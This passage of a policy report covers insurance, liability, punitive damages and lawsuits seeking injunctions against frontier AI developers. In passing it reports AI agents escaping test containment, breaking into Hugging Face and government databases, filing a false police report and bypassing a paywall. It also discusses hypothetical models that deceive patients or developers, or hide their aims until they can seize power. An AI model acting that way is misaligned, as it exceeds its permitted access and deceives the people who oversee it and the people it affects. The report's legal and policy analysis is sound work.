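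- If payment depends on a developer's own losses, courts may first have to decide what it owes. Merck's dispute over the NotPetya attack lasted more than six years, twice the term of a typical bond.
- If payment depends on losses across the insurance industry, someone must decide which losses AI caused. That is hard when AI is one cause among several.
- If payment depends on a measurement, AI has no general equivalent of wind speed.
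- If payment depends on a model of the loss, both sides must first agree on a model, and published estimates for one type of AI-assisted crime already span a factor of 200.

A bond for outages could avoid most of these problems, because anyone can measure how many hours a named AI model is unavailable. It would pay after a 24-hour outage but not after a biological attack in which AI's role was disputed.

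### Combining the layers for AI

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026 with Trout as lead author, combines these ideas. Private insurers, a mutual of frontier developers and catastrophe bonds would supply cover, and the government would absorb losses beyond that cover. The rest of the industry might also have to pay what a bankrupt developer could not. In return for its backstop, the government could charge a premium and require better security and more openness. It could also give insurers summary results from its classified tests of AI models, which no private company could produce.

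CSIS supports a similar design and credits the July report with suggesting about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. A $25 billion pool would cover the rest of the $20 billion loss, but five equal contributors would each owe $3.9 billion. In its formal recommendation, CSIS prefers the nuclear scheme as a model, but elsewhere it calls for a backstop like the terrorism act's. Taxpayers share losses much sooner under the terrorism act than under the nuclear scheme, which has the industry pay billions first.

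CSIS wants the law to define the trigger in advance by specifying what kind of model failure counts, how large the losses must be and which official certifies the event. Certifying an AI event would be harder than certifying a reactor accident, which happens at one known site. A faulty AI model could cause thousands of separate losses, some of which might look like ordinary business mistakes.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* suggests asking which obstacle to insurance each scheme removes. A government backstop limits how much private insurers can lose, but it does not make the losses independent or their probability easier to estimate, so insurers would still struggle to price the layers of coverage below it.

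### Subsidies, bailouts and regulation

A government backstop has value even in years without a disaster. If the government had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of paying $50 billion, its promise would be worth about $50 million a year. Unless developers paid at least that much for it, taxpayers would be subsidising them. CSIS overlooks this when it says that a backstop would cost nothing if it never had to pay.

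Critics make the same complaint about the Price-Anderson Act. The Act has earned the government a modest profit, but no accident has yet exceeded the first layer. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the US industry's liability for a similar accident would stop at $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that victims can count on that money, whereas an ordinary lawsuit might bring them less or take longer. They may be right, but the limit still spares reactor owners part of the cost of their worst accidents.

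The subsidy could remain even without a backstop, because governments tend to rescue important industries and help disaster victims whatever they said beforehand. Developers that expect this have less reason to be careful. It could therefore be better to create a backstop and charge for the risk than to leave an unspoken promise of free help. But governments are poor at setting such charges, as Trout concedes, citing US flood insurance. He also found little sign of a public subsidy after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. A rescue may be less likely when a company is clearly at fault and can pay.

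Insurance might also crowd out regulation, because legislators who believe insurers are managing the risk may not hire the experts or pass the laws they otherwise would. Trout answers that insurance and regulation can support each other. Insurers may behave better if they fear stricter laws, and a safeguard they have tested can later become compulsory, as airbags did. But this depends on the government keeping enough expertise to notice when insurers are failing.

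### Losses above the top layer

Each scheme stops somewhere, except perhaps the July 2026 design, which does not give a ceiling for the government's share.

| Scheme | Most it would pay | Above that |
|---|---|---|
| Trout's mandate | About $2 billion or more per developer | The developer owes the rest, if it can pay |
| Price-Anderson Act | About $16.3 billion per reactor accident | Congress decides whether to pay |
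| Terrorism Risk Insurance Act | $100 billion a year | Congress decides whether to pay |
| Catastrophe bond | The sum that investors put in | The company that sponsored the bond bears the rest |
| July 2026 layered design | No stated ceiling | The government absorbs losses above the private layers |

Trout also considers limiting developers' liability, which would make insurance cheaper. He expects little harm from this if the limit is high, because he thinks that beyond some level of damage, greater liability would not make anyone more careful. That is plausible for precautions that prevent both large and very large accidents, but doubtful for a precaution that matters only in the worst cases, such as refusing to train a model that might escape human control.

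These schemes could reduce the risk of extinction only where it shares causes with insurable disasters. Better containment during testing, for instance, could prevent both an expensive break-in and extinction. But an insurer that owes at most $2 billion has no financial reason to require a safeguard that prevents only extinction.

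## Using damages to charge developers for catastrophic risk

A court can order a developer to pay more than any insurer has agreed to cover. Damages could give developers a reason to prevent disasters that insurers would not pay for, if someone can bring the claim and the developer can pay it. According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Trump administration would rather rely on such lawsuits than write new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that AI's creators should be "liable for what they build and generate".

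The case for liability starts from the fact that a developer can lose far less in a catastrophe than the world can. Weil gave Filan the example of a system with a 50% chance of earning its developer $100 billion and a one in a million chance of destroying the world. At $10 million a life, eight billion deaths would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. The expected loss is therefore $80 billion, which is more than the expected gain of $50 billion, so the world should refuse the bet. But a developer that could lose at most $20 billion would put its own expected loss at $20,000 and would gain by accepting.

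### The negligence formula

Negligence law already contains a simple risk model. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge with nobody aboard broke loose in New York Harbor and sank, and a federal appeals court had to decide whether its owner should have kept an attendant on it. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of the precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, times the loss, *L*. An owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

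*B* < *P* × *L*

Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so it makes sense to compare a precaution's cost with how much it lowers the expected loss. Suppose a $5 million test would cut the chance of a $2 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The expected loss would fall by $10 million, so a developer that skips the test is negligent. If the test cut the chance only to 0.9%, the expected loss would fall by only $2 million, and the developer could reasonably skip it.

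Under this formula, developers whose models could cause a global disaster owe a great deal of care. If the loss would be $100 trillion, roughly a year of world economic output, a safeguard that lowers the probability of the disaster by 1 in 10 million is worth $10 million.

But courts seldom do this arithmetic. They usually ask a jury what a reasonable person would have done, and the plaintiff has to identify a specific precaution that would have prevented the injury. Identifying one is hard when nobody knows how to make an advanced system safe. Weil told Filan that a plaintiff might succeed if, for example, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both used a standard safeguard and Meta did not. Official guidelines would also help plaintiffs, because ignoring them is evidence of negligence. Breaking a binding safety rule can establish negligence automatically.

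Developers can be liable under this rule because they owe a duty of care to everyone they foreseeably put at risk, including people who never signed a contract with them, as an article in Lawfare explains. But ordinary damages cover only the harm that happened, so a plaintiff who proved that a developer had carelessly risked extinction would still recover only for their own injury.

### Is frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

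US courts apply strict liability, which holds people liable even if they were not careless, to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. In the Noema essay, Weil describes these as uncommon activities that can create large risks for others even when done carefully.

Strict liability can change whether a company undertakes an activity at all. Suppose a developer has taken every reasonable precaution and expects to earn $30 million more by releasing a model now than by waiting six months for better safety tests. If releasing early adds $50 million of expected harm to strangers, the developer will still release now if it is liable only for negligence, but will wait if it is strictly liable.

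Training a frontier model fits one part of the definition fairly well, because only a few companies do it. Using AI is now common, so the argument is weaker for a business that only deploys someone else's model. People disagree about whether great danger remains despite reasonable care. A judge decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, so a judge who doubted the warnings about AI could reject strict liability before a jury heard any estimate of the risk. Weil thinks courts have the power to extend the rule to frontier AI, but told Filan that they probably won't without more persuasion, because they are unlikely to treat any software development as abnormally dangerous.

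Product liability is often called strict too, but it would add little. A plaintiff who blames a product's design must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, which raises the same difficulty as negligence. Product liability also applies only to commercial sellers. OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so the model might not have counted as a product.

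Strict liability could also leave the people it protects worse off, Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, if the cost of insuring them against injury rises by more than the extra safety is worth. This objection is serious for everyday injuries, which people can often insure against cheaply themselves, but weaker for catastrophes, which neither the victims nor the developer can fully insure against. Weil responds to the related worry about innovation by arguing that liability slows a developer significantly only when the expected harm approaches the benefits, which is when society should want the developer to slow down.

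### What a developer cannot or need not pay

Even strict liability deters less when the damage could exceed what a developer can pay. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and insurance, and runs a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only $20 million. A $100 million safeguard that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $500 million but the developer's expected payment by only $10 million, so a developer interested only in profit would not buy it.

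Developers can also avoid paying damages because the cause of harm is hard to trace. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that responsibility may be split among the company that built a model, the cloud provider that hosts it, the business that customised it and the user who gave it a task. Many US states let a victim collect the full sum from any one of the companies responsible, which can then sue the others for their shares. That helps only if the victim can show that at least one of them is legally responsible, and few precedents settle who pays for damage by a rogue AI agent, according to Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026). The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Stanciuc reported a warning from Weil, now at the University of Houston,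 that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable".

Some contributions to a disaster are too indirect to support a lawsuit. If a developer publishes details that help its competitors catch up, and one of them then rushes out an unsafe model, the victims can't realistically sue the first developer.

In 2024 Anthropic told California lawmakers that it favoured holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes if they had fallen short of best practice. Weil objected that best practice may not be good enough in a field with unsolved technical problems, and that a company can't be held responsible after human extinction.

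### Weil's punitive damages

Weil proposes collecting the money earlier. Courts sometimes add punitive damages to a victim's compensation, usually to punish outrageous conduct. Weil would use them when an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been far worse. The developer would then pay for the uninsurable risk it had created as well as for the harm it did.

In Weil's main example, a company asks an AI system to run a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The system's makers didn't intend this, and they could not have been confident in advance that its failure would be so limited.

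Suppose training and releasing a system creates a 1 in 10 million chance of a $100 trillion loss, which is an expected loss of $10 million. If the same conduct has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident for which victims can sue, the developer will pay punitive damages only 1 time in 100. The award must be $10 million ÷ 0.01, or $1 billion, for the developer's expected payment to equal the expected loss.

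With several victims or kinds of accident, the court has to divide the charge. Weil gives a formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

*S* is one plaintiff's punitive award, and *N* is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. *C*ₚ is that plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and *C*ₜ is the total compensation the developer should have expected to owe when it released the system. If the only possible accident has a 1% chance of happening and does $10 million of harm, then *C*ₚ is $10 million, *C*ₜ is 1% of that, or $100,000, and the award is again $1 billion.

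The last fraction measures how closely the accident is related to the disaster. *E*ₚ is an elasticity that equals 1 if precautions that halve injuries like the plaintiff's also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. *E*ₐ is the average elasticity for all the injuries. Suppose two victims each suffer $5 million of harm in the same incident, one because the AI deceived them (elasticity 1) and one because it misread a date (0.2). The first would receive about $833 million and the second about $167 million.

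The formula gives a developer little reason to prevent only the small accidents. If the developer halves their probability without making a catastrophe less likely, the award doubles to $2 billion and the developer's expected payment stays at $10 million. If the developer halves the risk of catastrophe, the award falls to $500 million.

However, Weil suggests a shortcut that would undo this, which is to estimate *C*ₜ by simply adding up the compensable harm the system has actually done. In the example, that is $10 million, not $100,000, so the award would be only $10 million and the developer would expect to pay $100,000 for a $10 million risk. The shortcut works only if the small accident was almost certain. Otherwise, a court has to estimate the probabilities of both the small accident and the disaster.

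The developer must also be able to pay the award. If the 1 in 10 million chance were of extinction, valued at $80 quadrillion, the award would be $800 billion. A developer with $20 billion could pay the full award only if the chance of extinction were no more than 1 in 400 million. Above that, it faces the same maximum penalty however large the risk it creates. Weil recognises this limit. Punitive damages can charge for disasters up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 small accidents for every catastrophe, but only up to ten times that loss if there are ten. Insurance may not help much, because states such as California and New York don't let insurers pay punitive damages.

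According to an announcement from Harvard College (2026), Weil's wider plan would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. That would give the insurer, a more cautious party, a say in the decision when a developer doesn't believe the risk is real.

### Limits on punitive damages

Current law does not allow Weil's remedy in most cases. Plaintiffs must generally prove malice or recklessness to win punitive damages, and that is even harder than proving negligence. The Institute for Law & AI argues that this requirement fits poorly with the goal of deterrence.

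The Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected a punitive award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation. It indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. In Weil's scheme, the $1 billion punitive award would be 100 times the $10 million in ordinary damages. At a ratio of nine to one, the developer would owe $90 million in punitive damages after an accident, so it would expect to pay $900,000, or 9% of the risk it created.

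The Court has allowed higher ratios, and in 1993 it upheld a punitive award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim far more than it did. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case. Nearly all of the $1 billion would reflect a risk to such people, so the ruling may be a greater obstacle than the ratio.

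The legal scholars Polinsky and Shavell proposed a simpler version of the idea decades ago. They argued that punitive damages should make up for cases in which wrongdoers escape liability. If only one victim in four sued, each successful plaintiff would receive four times the loss. Weil told Filan that courts did not follow that proposal and probably won't follow Weil's. State legislatures could remove the recklessness requirement. A statute would also give developers notice of what they might owe, which could ease the constitutional problem, although no state can override the Supreme Court on due process.

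### Who estimates the probability

Expert witnesses for each side would estimate the risk that the developer should have seen in that particular system when training or releasing it, and a jury would choose between their estimates. Weil suggests that specialists ask, for each route to catastrophe, whether the system could take it and then how likely the system would be to do so. Adding up the risks from each route gives a minimum for *N*, since the specialists may have missed some routes.

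The second stage is much harder to estimate. If a system has a 20% chance of being able to cause the disaster and a 1 in 2 million chance of doing so if able, the overall risk is 1 in 10 million. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1 in 2 million, researchers would need about six million trials without a failure. Those trials would also have to resemble real opportunities to cause a disaster, so researchers would have to rely mostly on judgement to estimate the second probability.

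If one expert puts the probability at 1 in 10 million and another at 1 in 10,000, the award in the example could be $1 billion or $1 trillion. Weil answers that individual juries need not be accurate, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. That is true only if errors in both directions cancel out. Suppose half of all juries would award $100 million and the other half $1.9 billion, for an average of $1 billion. If the developer can pay no more than $1 billion, it pays only $550 million on average.

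The economist Robin Hanson proposed limiting juries' discretion with a fixed formula that raises damages for each item an accident matches on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil finds the formula arbitrary and many of the items hard to judge yes or no. A legislature could still write a better formula into law if researchers found one with inputs that juries could estimate.

Developers' own records would often be the best evidence, which gives developers a reason not to measure risks or write them down. Weil's standard partly addresses this by counting what a developer should have known, but a jury may find it hard to decide what a test would have shown if nobody ran it.

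Trout doubts that damages for related accidents would make clear to developers which dangers to reduce, and prefers the charge before training described earlier. Weil objects to such a tax because two AI models of the same size can differ greatly in danger, whereas a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. But Weil's formula also requires an estimate of how risky the model was at the time of training. The advantage of a lawsuit is that the court makes this estimate later, when it can examine a real failure and the developer's files.

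### Catastrophes without a warning

Punitive damages work only if developers expect smaller accidents with the same causes to come before a catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face is close to the kind of case Weil has in mind, because the victim could in principle sue and the model had escaped the limits of its test. A model that hid its aims until it could seize power would cause no such accidents beforehand. Weil accepts that this is a real concern and that, if these smaller accidents turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve models before release, as they do for new drugs.

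Developers might also learn to prevent the accidents that serve as warnings without preventing the catastrophe. For instance, they could train a model never to deceive a patient but leave it willing to deceive its developers about something larger. Weil concedes this problem in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and replies that it is why elasticity should carry heavy weight in the formula. That weight does help direct damages to the right accidents, but it cannot help if no accident happens, because then nobody has a case to bring.

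In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil nonetheless argues that liability should be the main way to govern frontier AI, replying to scholars who see it as a stopgap until regulation arrives. Weil's main argument is that the government needn't know which precautions work. This argument is strong for accidents that a developer can foresee and pay for, but much weaker for a catastrophe that comes before any such accident.

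### Shared residual liability

Another way to deal with judgment-proof developers is to make the rest of the industry pay the damages they can't. Benjamin Gil Friedman proposed this arrangement, called shared residual liability, for frontier AI companies in a 2025 paper. Trout lists it among market-based approaches to governing AI.

Suppose five developers can each pay $20 billion, and one causes a $60 billion disaster. It pays its $20 billion, and the other four pay $10 billion each. The maximum victims could recover rises from $20 billion to $100 billion. As with the mutual insurer that Trout proposes, each developer would have a reason to watch the others. Courts also wouldn't have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened.

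But a developer that spent money to make a competitor safer would receive only part of the benefit. In the example, a $3 billion safeguard that was certain to prevent the disaster would save the other four developers $40 billion in total, so it would be well worth buying jointly. Competitors may not share their plans, however, or may fear antitrust lawsuits. Careful companies would also pay for damage caused by careless ones. The arrangement would not deter damage beyond $100 billion, or extinction.

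### Bills to widen or limit liability

Legislators disagree about whether developers should face more liability or less. Recent proposals include:

- **AI LEAD Act.** Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced this bill in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, so that people harmed by defective ones could sue (Senator Josh Hawley's office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025)).
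- **A broader Senate draft.** It would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers and override state AI rules. Nobody had formally introduced it when Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* appeared in 2026.
- **Illinois SB 3444.** This bill, pending in April 2026 with OpenAI's support, would limit lawsuits over the largest harms (Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026)).
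- **ARCH Act.** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published this model bill for states in July 2026. It would impose strict liability for catastrophes (Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026)).
- **A duty of care.** Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September 2026 that would impose one on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).
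- **Hacking by AI agents.** Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators liable in civil and criminal law (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).
- **CLAIM Act.** Representative Lori Trahan released this draft in October 2026 (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It would make developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care.

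Pending federal bills lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends on January 3, 2027. The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive (*Catastrophic Liability*, 2025, references). The directive would have made it easier for victims to prove that a company's fault had caused their harm.

The Illinois bill would protect a developer from liability for harms such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. A developer that was careless but not reckless, and that had published its reports, could therefore owe full damages for ten deaths but nothing for a hundred. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes instead that developers that accept private oversight gain protection from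 tort claims over users' misuse of their models.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposed making developers alone strictly liable, up to a cap, as in the nuclear industry. Trout sees little harm in a high cap, since no company can pay more than it has anyway. Weil replies that a cap makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims, not to prevent catastrophe.

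The ARCH Act would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Victims could sue after 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. They would not have to prove negligence or a defect, and a developer could not defend itself by arguing that the AI had acted on its own. Contracts that pass a developer's liability under the act to its customers would be void. Each frontier developer that contributed to the model that caused the harm would be liable for the full damages. Unlike shared residual liability, the act would not make developers with no connection to that model pay.

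Victims would still have to prove that the AI caused the harm. The act also does not require insurance or provide for punitive damages for uninsurable risk, so it would not solve the problem of judgment-proof developers. A near miss that injured 20 people would usually fall below its thresholds and remain under existing law.

Weil told Filan that reform in even one state would be very valuable, but Congress could prevent it. In June 2026 two House members released a draft bill that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). That ban might well cover a state law that imposed strict liability for training a frontier model.

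## Using warnings of catastrophe in injunctions and investor disclosures

A developer pays damages only after someone suffers harm, but a court can issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, before any harm occurs. An injunction can also restrain a judgment-proof developer, one that could never pay the damages from a catastrophe, because the developer can still obey an order to stop training a model.

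By November 2026, state governments and nonprofits had asked US courts for several such orders.

| Plaintiff | Defendants | Order sought |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | OpenAI | No new models without outside oversight |
| Eight other states | OpenAI | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they follow human values |
| Four nonprofits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies | No models more capable than the best they had on November 12, 2026 |
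| California | OpenAI | An injunction, an end to the alleged nuisance, and civil penalties |

Florida filed its request on September 28 in a court in Highlands County, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). It was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). After the filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until they had more safeguards. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the lawsuit influenced that decision. The eight states sued separately in October, but they use the same lawyers and large parts of their complaints are identical, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

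### The complaint of November 12, 2026

The nonprofit plaintiffs ask for the most. They are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, and their evidence is what AI models have done and what the companies' leaders have said. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the break-in at Hugging Face, then lists lesser-known incidents in which AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts.

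The warnings come from the defendants themselves. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Elon Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". A Google DeepMind paper described human-level AI as plausible by 2030, with harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The plaintiffs say of these warnings that the "Defendants are not wrong".

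They call five practices unlawful, which Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog post, lists:

- letting AI systems build better AI systems, known as recursive self-improvement
- trying to build AI that equals or far surpasses people
- deploying advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying AI that breaks into other people's computers
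- deploying AI that its developers may be unable to contain

California's Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice counts as unlawful if it breaks another law, and no law forbids building superintelligence. The plaintiffs therefore argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. The state's civil code defines a nuisance broadly, as something that injures health or obstructs the free use of property. A nuisance is public if it affects a considerable number of people. Hacking by AI agents fits the property part of the definition fairly well. To apply the definition to superintelligence, a court would have to accept that a danger can be a nuisance before it has hurt anyone.

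According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the plaintiffs want an order barring the defendants from developing or deploying systems more capable than their best at the time of filing. The order would also stop AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into more capable AI. As of November 13, no defendant had filed a response and Bot Mutiny had found no ruling.

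Within days California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court, also calling the company a public nuisance, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported. Bonta's case depends much less on speculation about the future. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed weeks of signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable".

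The penalties may matter less than the injunction. The law allows up to $2,500 for each violation, so 80 violations would cost OpenAI at most $200,000. Bonta could count violations differently, for instance one per misled customer.

### The right to sue

To sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the challenged practice. Voters added this condition in 2004, after lawyers had used the law to extract settlements from small businesses without an injured client. A nonprofit's fear of extinction is not itself a loss of money or property, so the plaintiffs stress the staff time and money they diverted from other work.

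That may be enough in California. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the association spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy on referrals outside its network. The state's Supreme Court accepted this as a loss of money or property, provided that the organisation was protecting a mission it already had and did not count the cost of the lawsuit. Irreplaceable's claim is similar. The Alliance for Secure AI has a harder case to make, because warning people about AI is its ordinary work and the companies could argue that it diverted no resources.

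Federal courts are stricter about standing. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing" by campaigning against something it opposes. State courts do not have to follow federal standing rules, which is presumably one reason the nonprofits filed in San Francisco.

The plaintiffs must still connect the loss to each defendant. The incidents named at the start of the complaint involve models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If Irreplaceable moved its staff because of those incidents, Meta will say it didn't cause the loss.

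The size of the risk has almost no role here. Two hundred hours of staff time would count the same as a loss whether the chance of extinction were 1 in 10 or 1 in a billion. As attorney general, Bonta can sue under the same law without having lost anything.

### How likely the harm must be

A California appeals court held in 2000 that a judge can't base an injunction on fears about what may happen, and needs evidence of a realistic prospect that the defendant will do what the injunction would prohibit. The nonprofits can easily meet that condition, because AI companies announce their plans to build more capable models. But they will struggle to show that the next model will injure the public.

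Since a trial may be years away, a plaintiff can also ask for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the judgment. California judges consider how likely the plaintiff is to win and which side would suffer more in the meantime. A strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other, but judges won't grant the injunction if the plaintiff has no chance of winning. When a public body is reasonably likely to win under a law that provides for injunctions, judges presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. This presumption would help Bonta.

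A plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction in federal court must show that irreparable harm is likely. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), a dispute over naval sonar and whales, the Supreme Court rejected a lower court's view that a possibility of such harm was enough.

The federal judge Richard Posner once wrote the balance as a formula. Let *P* be the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, *H*ₚ the harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the injunction, and *H*₍d₎ the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. The judge should grant it if

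*P* × *H*ₚ > (1 − *P*) × *H*₍d₎

Suppose a pause until trial would cost a developer $20 billion, and refusing the pause would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. *H*ₚ is then $1 billion, and the judge should refuse unless the plaintiff is more than 95% likely to win. If the disaster is extinction, valued as before at $80 quadrillion, *H*ₚ becomes $80 trillion, and a 1 in 4,000 chance of winning is enough to justify the pause. The legal argument is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on a loss that no court has ever had to value and a probability that no expert can check.

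Few judges have said openly that a severe enough harm should justify an injunction at a lower probability. Justice Howard Ryan of the Illinois Supreme Court did so in *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), where a village wanted a hazardous waste dump closed. He agreed with the court's decision to order the company to remove the waste. His opinion isn't binding in California, but the nonprofits need its reasoning.

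### Which experts and warnings count as evidence

A judge can stop a plaintiff from using an expert's estimate if it is too speculative. In *Sargon v. USC* (2012), a small maker of dental implants claimed that a botched clinical trial had stopped it from becoming a market leader. Its expert put the lost profits at anywhere from $200 million to more than $1 billion, depending on how innovative a jury thought the company was. California's Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude this testimony as speculation. Expert estimates of AI catastrophe risk vary far more widely, and earlier surveys and tournaments showed that they rest mostly on personal judgement.

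Federal judges apply a different rule, from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993). They consider whether anyone can test the expert's method, whether other specialists have reviewed it, its error rate and whether the field accepts it. A forecast of extinction is hard to test and has no known error rate. An engineer's account of how agents escaped a test environment would do much better under either rule.

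A company's own statements, including warnings from its executives, are generally admissible against it, even when the same statements from an outsider would be hearsay. So the nonprofits can use Dario Amodei's figure of about 25% against Anthropic without first showing that the method behind it was sound, but they can't necessarily use it against Google. Altman made the 2015 remark years before he became OpenAI's chief executive, so it may not count as a statement by the company.

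Amodei's estimates may still be weak evidence even if they are admissible. The complaint gives 25% as his estimate of the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, gives his probability that AI destroys humanity as 10% to 25%. Those are different events, and neither figure is about Anthropic's next model. A defence lawyer would ask how much the risk would fall if the judge granted the order, which can't be worked out from either figure.

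OpenAI's 80 losses of control are better evidence because they happened and OpenAI counted them. A court would also need the number of tests to turn the count into a rate. Eighty escapes in 1,000 tests would mean that containment failed 8% of the time, while 80 in ten million would suggest that it nearly always worked. Bonta complains that OpenAI has refused to detail all the incidents it knows about, and an order to hand over those records might be the most useful early result of the case.

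### Whether a judge should decide

A judge who believed the warnings might still decline to act on them. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a blog analysis of the complaint, finds the evidence of safety problems substantial but the case for the specific injunction requested much harder to make. Evidence that a technology is dangerous does not establish that a court has the authority to suspend it. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* also reported scepticism among lawyers about suing before a disaster.

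California judges can abstain from an unfair competition case if deciding it would mean setting complex economic policy or doing a regulator's job. The companies could point out that the legislature considered frontier AI in 2025 and chose to require safety reports rather than a halt. The plaintiffs could answer that a law requiring reports doesn't permit anyone to create a nuisance. They could add that the White House accord OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September 2026 has no mandatory timeline or penalty, as EconoTimes notes, so abstaining would not leave the matter to a regulator with power to act.

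Federal judges can decline to order a remedy even when they accept that the harm is real. In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), a federal appeals court accepted that climate change was injuring the young people who had sued, but dismissed the case because it concluded that only Congress and the president could order the kind of national plan they wanted.

The order would be hard to word. A company has to know what an injunction forbids before a judge can punish it for disobeying, and "more capable" has no agreed measure. A new model might be better at designing proteins and worse at hacking. If the limit applied to each company separately, it would also keep the leader ahead by forbidding the others to catch up. The order would bind only the defendants, so if another developer reached the same abilities six months later, the order would only have delayed much of the danger.

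Courts have less drastic options. In *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), a company was dumping waste that contained asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, which supplied several towns with drinking water. A federal appeals court found that nobody could put a probability on the harm, but still held that the company must stop, and gave it reasonable time to move the waste onto land. The court relied on a pollution statute that let it act against discharges *endangering* health, so Congress had already decided that a court need not wait for proof of illness. The Unfair Competition Law has no such wording. Still, a judge could order better containment and monitoring of tests, for which Bonta's evidence is strong, without ruling on superintelligence.

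### The lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider

Courts have heard one earlier group of requests to prevent the end of the world, which concerned the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Before it began operating in 2008, a few people feared that its collisions might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN, which built the collider, replied that cosmic rays have been causing collisions at least as energetic for billions of years without destroying the planet.

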